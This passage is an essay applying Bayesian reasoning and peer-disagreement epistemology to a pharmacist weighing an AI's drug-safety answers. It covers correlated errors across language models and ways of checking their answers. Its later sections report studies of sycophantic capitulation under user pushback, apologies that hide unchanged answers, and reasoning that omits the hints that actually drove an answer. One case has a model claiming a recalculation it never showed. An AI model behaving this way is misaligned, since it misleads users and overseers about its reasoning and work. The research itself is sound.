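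This information makes almost no difference when you both do the sum once in your heads. Suppose each of you makes an ordinary slip 5% of the time, and that something odd happens to each of you once in a thousand times. You can rule out the odd explanations for yourself but not for her. When you disagree, the chance that the mistake is hers is roughly

(0.05 + 0.001) / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.001) ≈ 0.505

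If careful checking reduces ordinary slips to one in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 0.99. The personal information hasn't changed, but the odd explanations are now far more likely than a slip.

Lackey takes cases like this to show that we should give up independence. Christensen disagrees, because the argument for dismissing the other person's answer doesn't rely on your own. You could have made that argument before you saw the bill: "If I check this carefully and she still gets something else, she is probably joking or unwell." Christensen seems right to me about the restaurant, but that doesn't settle whether Lackey's broader account works. Besong argues that her account gives the wrong result in a variation on the well-known Tom Grabit case.

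When an AI calls a prescription safe and a pharmacist thinks it obviously isn't, something odd may have gone wrong on the AI's side. The software may have attached the wrong patient's record, or the AI may have read "daily" as "weekly" on a poor scan. The pharmacist can't rule out such errors from the answer alone, but she can rule out many of her own by rereading the prescription and checking the drug's name. She should do this before concluding that the AI is at fault. Similarly, if a calculator shows 5 when you meant to enter 2 + 2, you most likely pressed 3 instead of 2, and you can find out by entering the sum again.

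But being sober and attentive doesn't protect you from a mistake that your whole profession makes. For years doctors avoided giving beta-blockers to people with heart failure, because these drugs weaken the heartbeat. The drugs are now a standard treatment for many of those patients. A doctor in the 1970s who heard this from a reliable source would have found it absurd, and he couldn't have discovered his mistake by examining his own state of mind.

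### How often an absurd-looking answer is right

Under Elga's rule, the absurdity of the other party's answer is a circumstance of the disagreement, so you need to estimate how often you are right when their answer looks insane to you. The estimate is high for restaurant bills. It would be lower if your friend found your answer just as insane and each of you had been right in about half of your past disagreements of this kind.

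The pharmacist can work out an estimate for the AI. It gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000. Suppose 40% of these, or 200, look absurd to her. If 1% of its 9,500 correct answers also look absurd to her, that is another 95. The probability that an absurd-looking answer is right is then

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.0095 / 0.0295 ≈ 0.32

If 5% of its correct answers look absurd to her, the probability is

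(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.0475 / 0.0675 ≈ 0.70

The AI and its tendency to make absurd errors are the same in both calculations, which differ only in how often a true answer looks absurd to her. The table also gives her accuracy if she rejects every absurd-looking answer and accepts the rest.

| Correct answers that look absurd | Chance that an absurd-looking answer is right | Her accuracy if she rejects all of them |
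|---|---|---|
| 1% (95 answers) | 32% | 96.05% |
| 2.1% (200 answers) | 50% | 95% |
| 5% (475 answers) | 70% | 92.25% |

One of Lackey's proposals is to follow an authority except when what it tells you is highly doubtful. A pharmacist in the top row who did this would be right more often than the AI, which is right 95% of the time. In the bottom row, the same policy would give her 275 fewer right answers in every 10,000 than the AI.

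Grundmann's point about the red light doesn't rule out this use of the impression. Widgets under a red light look equally red whether or not the colleague was joking, so how red they look is no evidence either way. But if the AI's wrong answers look absurd 40 times as often as its right ones, then an answer's looking absurd is evidence that it's wrong. The pharmacist could discover that ratio by counting, without using any pharmacology. Grundmann might accept the count as evidence from outside the domain, since it concerns the AI and her reactions to it. He would still be right that the strength of the impression proves nothing by itself, because until she has some idea of the rates, a very strong sense of absurdity could belong in any row of the table.

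These figures already account for her disagreement with the AI, assuming she disagrees with every answer she finds absurd, so she shouldn't count her own verdict again. They also split up the disagreements behind the earlier 77%. In the top row, 295 of the 1,850 disagreements involve an absurd-looking answer. The AI is right in only 32% of these, but in 86% of the other 1,555. So if she finds the AI's answer surprising but not absurd, she should be more than 77% confident that it is right.

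### Truths that look absurd

Grundmann thinks that experts' true claims often look absurd to laypeople. Imagine a rope lying tightly around the earth's equator. If you made it 12 metres longer and raised it evenly, how far above the ground would it be? Most people guess almost nothing, because 12 metres is tiny compared with a rope 40,000 kilometres long. The answer is about 1.9 metres. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so adding 12 metres to the circumference adds

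12 / 2π ≈ 1.9 metres

to the radius. The size of the earth drops out of the calculation, and the same extra length would lift a rope around a football by the same distance.

His other examples include the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers her a switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in the studies Grundmann cites, an average of 85% of people stayed with their first choice. Another example is the collapse of the World Trade Center's twin towers, which fell in 14 to 16 seconds, while an object dropped from the top would have taken 9. Some people found such a fast collapse so hard to believe that they inferred a controlled demolition, although engineers' simulations produced similar times.

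He accepts that a feeling of absurdity may be a reliable warning in ordinary life, but argues that it becomes a bias with experts, because their claims are more likely to be new or counterintuitive and so to clash with what laypeople already believe. This is a good reason to expect absurd-looking truths to be more common among experts' claims than in gossip. But his examples can't show that an absurd-looking verdict is usually true, because he chose them for being true and surprising. A list of absurd-looking verdicts that were mistaken would be just as easy to compile.

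The rate must also differ a great deal between subjects. Many truths about relativity or probability look absurd to an adult, but hardly any about splitting a bill do. The pharmacist could estimate her rate without the AI. She could take 200 established facts about drug safety from a specialist reference work, mix them with false statements, and mark the ones that look absurd before checking the answers. If she marked two of the true ones, her rate would be about 1%, and if she marked ten, it would be 5%. The estimate would be rough, and she should choose facts from the areas where she uses the AI, because her rate is probably higher for drugs that treat a rare cancer than for common painkillers.

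The kind of errors a source makes also matters. A human specialist's errors may more often be plausible, because he would notice an absurd conclusion before announcing it. Suppose he is also right 95% of the time, but only 5% of his errors look absurd to the pharmacist, along with 1% of his correct answers. His absurd-looking answers are then right about 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the AI's. So she could reasonably believe a strange claim from a specialist and reject the same claim from an AI with an equally good record. That would change as AI systems improved. If the AI were right 99% of the time, with the other rates unchanged, its absurd-looking answers would be right 71% of the time.

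### Absurd answers from real systems

In the 2025 study by Normand and colleagues, the AI system confidently made absurd claims about Monomil XL. A pharmacist would know at once that this heart drug isn't an opioid. A patient who knew no pharmacology could still have become suspicious by comparing the three cases, because the system described the same product in three incompatible ways. Grundmann allows this kind of logical ground for suspicion. But the patient would need to see more than one answer, since each claim alone might have looked sensible to him.

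The opposite happened in March 2016, in the second game of a Go match between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. That doesn't prove the move was good, but strong players who studied it afterwards changed their minds about it, and it became one of the most admired moves in the history of Go.

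In the more recent ear-image study by Yi and colleagues, the AI was right in more than half of the cases where clinicians rejected its answer. The study didn't record which of those answers looked absurd to the clinicians and which merely seemed less likely than their own, so it doesn't provide the rate the pharmacist needs.

Go and drug labels are probably at opposite ends of the range. Expert Go players had never explored most possible positions, so a program could find good moves that looked wrong to all of them. The ingredients of a branded medicine are printed on the box, so a true statement about them should almost never look absurd to a pharmacist. The methotrexate prescription is closer to the drug label if the patient has arthritis. If he had cancer, the pharmacist should be less sure of her impression, because some cancer treatments use the drug on several days in a row, and that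 might look just as absurd to a pharmacist who has only dispensed it weekly.

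## How much agreement from people or other models adds

If the AI returns "safe" and the pharmacist still has doubts, she could ask a different AI or a colleague. If a second AI also returns "safe", how much more confident she should become depends on how likely it would have been to return "safe" if the first answer had been wrong.

### When a second opinion is evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman warned novices against simply going by the numbers when experts disagree. A guru may have thousands of followers who believe whatever he believes. Once you know his opinion, theirs give you no further evidence. For a second opinion to count, its source must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio of that agreement:

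P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes/no questions, and their errors are independent. The first model's answer alone has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. The second model agrees with 90% of the first's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, so its agreement multiplies those odds by 9. Their shared answer then has odds of 81 to 1, or a 98.8% chance of being right.

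Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, and the second errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong. In 1,000 questions, the first is wrong on 100. The second is wrong on 50 of these and on another 50 that the first gets right. They agree on the 850 questions they both get right and the 50 they both get wrong, so their shared answer is right on 850 of 900, or 94.4%. If the second model always copies the first, agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 90%.

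| When the second model errs | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first | 810 | 10 | 180 | 98.8% |
| In half the cases where the first errs | 850 | 50 | 100 | 94.4% |
| Exactly when the first errs | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90% |

After weighing her own verdict of "dangerous" against the first AI's "safe", the pharmacist had a credence of 0.77 in "safe". Suppose a second AI, also right 95% of the time, returns "safe" too, and her errors are independent of both systems'. Her credence should rise to 0.98 if the two AIs err independently, but only to 0.87 if the second errs in half the cases where the first does. If the second AI instead returns "dangerous", the two AIs' verdicts cancel out. That leaves only her own verdict, which is right 85% of the time, so her credence in "safe" falls to 0.15.

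A colleague's agreement works the same way. If another pharmacist who is right 85% of the time independently says "dangerous", the credence in "safe" falls from 0.77 to 0.37, so the two should favour their own answer over the AI's. If he is also wrong in half the cases where she is wrong, perhaps because they trained together, the credence falls only to 0.65, and the AI is still more likely to be right.

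### Does copying make an opinion worthless?

Elga and Kelly disagree about how to respond when a peer disagrees with you, but both accept that extra opinions count for little unless they are independent. Lackey challenged this in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's argument with an example. You are cheating on a logic exam, and you see that Anna has given one answer while Beth and Chad have given the other. All three are equally good at logic, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Does Chad's answer give you any more reason to accept Beth's?

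Lackey thinks Chad's agreement with Beth adds support if he used his own judgement, either by checking her answer or by considering whether she was reliable before he copied it. If he copied it blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to Chad being irrational and therefore not Beth's peer. Lackey therefore sees no need for a principle that discounts dependent opinions among peers.

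Barnett replies that a blind copier is exactly as accurate as the person he copies. If peers are people who are equally likely to be right, Chad is Beth's peer, yet his answer adds nothing. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies or thinks badly. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and one woman tells it from the head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the woman says "female", you should be about equally confident in each answer, because you can predict what all the strut users will say once you know what one of them said. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing to another if you could have predicted it with certainty from that other opinion.

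This account also explains why Lackey is right about a copier who checks. Suppose Beth is right 90% of the time, and Chad checks her answers before copying them, rejecting half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. His agreement doubles the odds that an answer is right from 9:1 to 18:1, a probability of 94.7%. That is slightly better than agreement from the separate model that shared half of the first model's errors. A checker who starts from someone else's answer can therefore be useful if he would reject enough wrong ones.

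Coady also argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. One apparent exception is someone who vets a source before copying its opinions. If a hospital's safety team tests an AI and then starts passing on its answers, you learn that the team found it reliable. But as Barnett points out about Chad, the evidence comes from the favourable assessment. You would have that evidence even if the team never passed on an answer, and each answer it passes on adds nothing more.

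### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 four-option questions, and those that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. When both models in a pair got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same developer matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

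These figures don't directly answer the pharmacist's question, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. She needs to know how often both models are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 15 models from nine developers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, where 0 would mean independent errors. In the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time, sharing half of their errors gives a correlation of 0.44. So for a typical second model, 94.4% is much more realistic than 98.8%.

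Choosing a model from another developer helped only a little. In Chen's easier tests, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. In the harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities and found no clear difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs. The models' errors had correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the measure.

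The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models will agree more often simply because they are right more often, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

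(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On yes/no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of answers. If they share half their errors, they agree on 90%, so their score on this measure is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. The researchers used a version that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to each option, and found that scores rose with the models' accuracy. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of 21 models on bioengineering questions, the strongest reasoning models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, although they came from several developers.

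Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of independent votes that *N* correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the correlation between them:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.44, ten models count as about two independent ones, and adding more models never raises that number above 2.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

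Even the formula may be too optimistic about large panels, because the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often everyone fails at once. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% is uncertain because it rests on so few failures, but even the low end of its 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction.

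The most favourable results come from questions with many possible wrong answers, where models that make mistakes can each give a different one. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition maths problems and compared ways of choosing among them. The model's own most common answer was right on 36.7% of the problems, while a four-model panel chose the right answer on 56.7%. Across 60 problems of this kind, the four models never all gave the same wrong answer.

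On four-option science questions, the panel's advantage was too small to be statistically significant, and all four members agreed on the same wrong answer to 3% of the questions. On a broad test with mostly ten options, they agreed on the same wrong answer to 14.3%. The 14.3% figure is probably too high for these models at their best, because the panel's consensus was right on only 46% of the broad test, while Chen measured one member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 85% on questions from the same test.

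### Where shared errors come from

Some models are closely related. Kim and colleagues compared a Llama model for text and images with the text-only Llama model it appears to be built on. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Models from different companies can be just as alike. When a Google model and a Writer model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer can also train a new model on another model's output, which may pass on mistakes along with knowledge, and a user may have no way to find out that this happened.

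Models with no such connection have often learned from much of the same text, including its errors, and developers train them in similar ways. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be more similar, and that this trend was clearer among models trained to follow instructions. They also found signs that changing a model's basic architecture may not make its errors much more distinctive. The evidence about causes is still preliminary because these studies mostly compared existing models rather than changing one feature at a time.

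Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. If two AIs are like the one in the earlier variant of the pharmacist's example, each is right on 99% of common combinations and 59% of rare ones, or 95% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the second errs in about a third of the cases where the first does, because most of their errors concern rare combinations. When they agree about a rare combination, their answer is right only 67% of the time. Agreement between two models that have never influenced each other can therefore give the pharmacist false confidence on the questions where a second opinion is most wanted.

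Some of the measured overlap in models' errors may come from flaws in the tests. In a small exploratory comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of 46 science questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as many as expected from their general preferences for certain letters. But models that agree on a "wrong" answer may be right if the answer key is mistaken, and Ding notes that some of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. In the study of estimation by small models, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible errors in the answer key, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

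### Agreement with and departure from human consensus

Models that learn from human writing tend to repeat what most of it says. If every reference work lists two drugs as a dangerous combination and an AI gives the same answer, that answer may add no evidence. A thousand websites that repeat a claim may all have taken it from one source, and an AI trained on them may repeat it again. People who agree may not have reached their answers independently either. If five pharmacists look up a combination in the same database, their shared answer counts roughly once. It would count for more if each had separately treated patients who took both drugs.

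Suppose the reference works are right about 97% of claims like this one, and the AI repeats 98% of their correct claims and 90% of their mistaken ones. The AI's agreement raises the probability that they are right only from 97% to 97.2%, while its disagreement lowers it to 87%. Disagreement is much stronger evidence than agreement, but even when the AI disagrees, the reference works are still far more likely to be right than wrong.

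A departure means that either the AI or the consensus is wrong. To judge which is more likely, the pharmacist should ask what evidence could have led the AI to the right answer when the reference works are wrong. It might have processed a trial published since their last edition, or a large set of patient records showing what happened to people who took both drugs. Suppose such evidence would lead it to depart from half of the mistaken claims instead of a tenth, and still from only 2% of the correct ones. If it then departed from the reference works, the probability that they are right would fall to 56%. Its agreement would also be stronger evidence, raising that probability to 98.4%.

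AlphaGo had evidence that didn't depend on human opinion. It had played huge numbers of games against itself, and the rules of Go determined who won each one. An AI that has only read about methotrexate has no comparable way to test whether daily doses are safe for arthritis. If it says they are, a misreading is the better explanation unless it can cite a study that the reference works overlooked and the pharmacist can find that study.

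The same question applies when two AIs both disagree with the consensus. If both learned from the same mistaken article, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than either answer alone. If one analysed patient records and the other worked from laboratory measurements of how the body breaks down the drugs, the pharmacist would have a good reason to take them seriously, even before other experts changed their minds.

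### Finding a more independent check

Asking the same model again is usually a weak check. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications and found that a model was between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong if it had got the first wrong. Another developer's model may be somewhat better, but a different kind of source is likely to be better still. The pharmacist could check an AI's claim about a drug interaction in a database that specialists maintain from clinical reports, and she could check a dose by doing the calculation herself or using ordinary software. If she asks another person, she should prefer someone who will look at the patient or the original studies to someone who will consult the same AI.

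Agreement from a less accurate source can add more than agreement from a more accurate one if the less accurate source makes different errors. When a model is right 90% of the time, agreement from another 90% model that shares half of its errors raises the chance that the answer is right to 94.4%. Agreement from an independent source that is right only about 65% of the time would raise it by the same amount. But an independent source still needs some accuracy to be useful. In *BioEVAL*, some of the models with the most distinctive patterns of success and failure were too inaccurate to contribute much to a vote.

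She should also keep the second source from seeing the first answer, unless she wants it to look for mistakes in that answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to adopt another system's wrong answer when that answer resembles the model's own errors. Showing one AI's answer to another could therefore remove disagreements that would have helped her notice a mistake.

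Agreement between models can be stronger evidence when the question isn't yes/no, because models that are both wrong may give different answers. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, and half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. On a yes/no question, an answer they agree on would be right 94.4% of the time. If they are asked for the highest safe dose instead, and their wrong answers match only one time in ten, that rises to 99.4%. Most of the gain disappears if one wrong answer is especially tempting. In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the shared answer would be right 95.1% of the time.

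If she regularly uses two AIs for yes/no questions, she can estimate how far they share errors by counting how often they disagree. If each is right with probability *a* and they disagree on a fraction *d* of questions, their shared answer is right with probability

(*a* − *d*/2) / (1 − *d*)

For two models that are each right 90% of the time and disagree on 10% of questions, this gives 94.4%. If they disagreed on only 2%, their agreement would raise her confidence only from 90% to 90.8%, and she would do better to use the time to look for another kind of evidence. She needs checked answers to estimate *a*, but she can count disagreements on every question she asks both models.

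## Asking again, asking for reasons and pushing back

The pharmacist can also go back to the AI that gave her the answer and ask again, ask for its reasons, or say that she disagrees. Each of these is a test, and how much she learns from the response depends on its likelihood ratio.

Suppose she writes "I don't think that's right", and the AI gives way in 30% of the disagreements where it was right and 45% of those where it was wrong. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the method. Before she pushes back, the odds that "safe" is correct are 1,425 to 425, or 77%. If the AI gives way, they become

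(1,425 / 425) × (0.30 / 0.45) ≈ 2.24

which is a probability of 69%. If it holds firm, they become

(1,425 / 425) × (0.70 / 0.55) ≈ 4.27

which is 81%. So even after the AI has come round to her view, she should think it was probably right the first time. Its concession would make "dangerous" the more probable answer only if it gave way more than 3.35 times as often when wrong as when right.

She would do badly if she always accepted the AI's final answer. In 1,850 disagreements, the AI would keep about 998 right answers and correct about 191 wrong ones. Its final answer would be right 1,189 times, or 64% of the time, compared with 77% for its first answer.

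### Asking again

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The pharmacist could ask her question again in ten new conversations. Suppose the AI gives the same answer all ten times in 90% of the disagreements where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. Ten answers of "safe" would then raise her credence in "safe" from 0.77 to 0.83. A mixed set would change it more, lowering it to 0.46.

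Counting is harder when the answers are sentences. "At most 20 mg a day" and "the daily limit is 20 milligrams" are different strings of text with the same meaning. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues dealt with this by grouping sampled answers that imply each other, and then measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. They call the measure semantic entropy. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, it is

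−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

summed over all the groups. Ten answers that all mean 20 mg have an entropy of 0. If eight mean 20 mg and two mean 40 mg, it is about 0.72, and if the ten split evenly between five doses, it is about 2.32. Higher entropy is a warning that the answer may owe more to chance than to anything the model has learned.

Neither counting answers nor measuring their entropy can detect an error the AI makes every time. If its training data contained a misprinted dose, it may return that dose in all ten conversations, with an entropy of 0. At the rates above, 255 of the AI's 425 wrong answers would pass the ten-repetition test. More repetitions would catch only the few of these where the AI occasionally gives a different answer.

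Rewording a question catches some errors that repeating it misses. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models moral questions in two forms, whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one. The pharmacist could likewise ask "Is this combination safe?" in one conversation and "Is this combination dangerous?" in another. If the AI gives the same yes-or-no answer to both, its answer depends on the wording, and she should give it much less weight.

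She should do this before she expresses any doubt. Without pressure, the models' lean towards "yes" or "no" was small, at most 6.6 percentage points on the moral questions. When the simulated user disagreed, the lean usually shifted towards "no", by up to 26.4 points. So if the AI answers "no" to "Is it safe?" after she objects, it may do so partly because of her objection and the form of the question.

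### Pushing back

Suppose the pharmacist tells an ideal AI, "I think you're wrong." If the AI knows both track records and learns only that she disagrees, Elga's rule lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.77, so it still answers "safe". It has good reason to switch only if she gives it new information, or if her objection leads it to recheck its work and find a mistake. Many models also switch out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

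In an early experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with lines such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to have a PhD in linguistics. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. Every model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell because most models had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

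Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still vary widely in how often they back down. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged 14 models on questions of fact, explanation and advice, and classified 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of abandoning its claim, at 0.8%, and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters had the highest, at 40%. The differences between models did not follow their general capability.

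The tone of the replies was a poor guide to their content. 85% validated the user, for example with praise or an apology. About a third explicitly apologised, and 59% of those still kept the original claim. A pharmacist who skims "You're right to question this, and I apologise" could miss that the answer is still "safe". In health advice, 57% of replies deferred to someone else, often by recommending a doctor. This is so common that a suggestion to consult a professional isn't a reliable sign of uncertainty about the answer.

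The study doesn't score whether holding firm or giving way was correct, so it doesn't show that the models that held firm were more reliable. A separate check found that about 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, so giving way on those questions would usually have been a mistake. The pharmacist also needs to know how often models give way when their first answer was wrong.

Some newer studies separate the two. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares each model's answer when the user gives no opinion with its answers when the user gives a correct or an incorrect one, and counts changes in both directions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dropping a right answer without new information from correcting a wrong one in response to evidence. As its title suggests, discouraging a model from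 dropping right answers can also make it worse at correcting wrong ones, so an AI that never gives way isn't ideal either.

Huang and Zhang also tested six models on arithmetic with known answers. In each problem, two counters changed over many rounds, and the model had to work out whether one of them ended above a threshold. When a simulated user mildly disputed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion.

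If the pharmacist's AI behaved like Haiku 4.5, its concessions would be evidence against her view. Suppose it conceded in 60% of the disagreements where it was right and 45% of those where it was wrong. A concession would then raise the probability of "safe" to 82%, and a refusal to concede would lower it to 71%.

The two models differed in whether they redid the work. Sonnet 4.6 showed a calculation in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite challenges. Under those challenges, at least 84% of the replies with a calculation ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any work. In one case it had correctly traced a problem through 54 rounds, but after the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation and gave a new, wrong value without showing one. If the AI changes its answer after the pharmacist objects, she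 should therefore look for a corrected step that she can follow, which is much better evidence for the new answer than an apology is.

The table applies several pairs of rates to her starting point of 77%, assuming they carry over to drug questions. The rates in the last row come from runs in which the researchers put a full worked solution into the conversation as Sonnet 4.6's answer. The solution was correct in some runs and contained an error in others.

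| Source of the rates | Gives way when right | Gives way when wrong | "Safe" if it gives way | "Safe" if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 30% | 45% | 69% | 81% |
| Laban and colleagues, "Are you sure?", average | 24.8% | 36.4% | 70% | 80% |
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4, all challenges | 10.4% | 30.3% | 54% | 81% |
| Huang and Zhang, Sonnet 4.6, worked solution | 6% | 57% | 26% | 88% |

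Only the result in the last row would justify switching to "dangerous" because the AI backed down. That result comes from 21 groups of arithmetic problems and one wording of the challenge, and a follow-up on new problems did not clearly confirm that a correct solution makes the AI less likely to abandon its answer.

The wording of the challenge matters because a model that resists one kind may yield to another. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, an opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pressure, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. Neither challenge moved Claude Opus 5. An AI like that would hold firm whether or not it was right, so its holding firm is no evidence that it is right.

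Models also conceded much more often on questions where their repeated answers had varied. If the pharmacist has already seen mixed answers, a concession gives her partly the same information, so she shouldn't multiply the two likelihood ratios as though the tests were independent.

Naming the answer you favour makes the test worse. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that doing so made three small open models follow the user more often, by 14 to 50 percentage points depending on the model and the task. On a yes/no question, "I think you're wrong" also reveals which answer you favour. "Please check each step again" reveals less and asks for the kind of work that made Sonnet 4.6's changes informative.

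Persistence can also make a concession less informative. Suppose the pharmacist objects up to five times, stopping if the AI concedes, and each objection independently has the original 30% chance of success if the AI was right or 45% if it was wrong. The AI would eventually concede in 83% of cases where it was right and 95% where it was wrong. If she considers only the fact that it eventually conceded, her credence in "safe" should be 0.75, only slightly below her starting credence.

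### Asking for reasons

A stated reason can give the pharmacist something to check, or it can simply persuade her. Current AI systems are very good at persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that pitted AI systems against people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the human experts chose and researched their issues in advance. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much for a children's charity as the canvassers did.

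Much of the systems' advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts matched an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This is a reason for caution, since an AI may be able to write a long and detailed paragraph for either answer. If an AI can write a convincing case for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, reading a convincing case should raise the pharmacist's credence in "safe" only from 0.77 to 0.78.

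The reasons an AI states may also differ from what produced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their explanations, the models almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for "A".

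Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones, but the experiments show that reading an AI's reasoning doesn't always reveal how it reached its answer.

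Suppose a technician's leading question prompted the AI to answer "safe", and the AI then supports that answer with a paragraph about enzymes. If the pharmacist can't check the paragraph, she is relying on the AI's word for both the answer and the explanation. If she can check it and finds that the enzymes do rule out an interaction, she has a good reason to believe the combination is safe, regardless of what produced the answer or whether the AI is honest or reliable.

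### Reasons she can check

Citations are often the easiest reasons to check. The pharmacist has to check whether the source exists, supports the AI's claim, and applies to this patient. Suppose the source fails at least one of these checks for 5% of the AI's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A failure would lower her credence in "safe" from 0.77 to 0.36, and a pass would raise it to 0.82. A pass can raise it further if the source settles the question, as a large trial of the same two drugs might.

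For a calculation, she can check the arithmetic separately from the figures that go into it. If the AI gives a daily limit of 300 mg because the patient weighs 60 kg and may take 5 mg per kilogram a day, she can do the multiplication herself, look up the 5 mg in a reference work and weigh the patient. An error in the multiplication, the dose or the weight would undermine the conclusion, however clearly the AI had explained it.

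Mathematics allows a stricter check, because software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others might be flawed. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland was concerned about the results without Lean verification. He expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

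Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error that also affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. Even the people who build a model can find a faulty written proof convincing. In February, OpenAI had published attempts at ten research problems, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt the company had been confident in was wrong.

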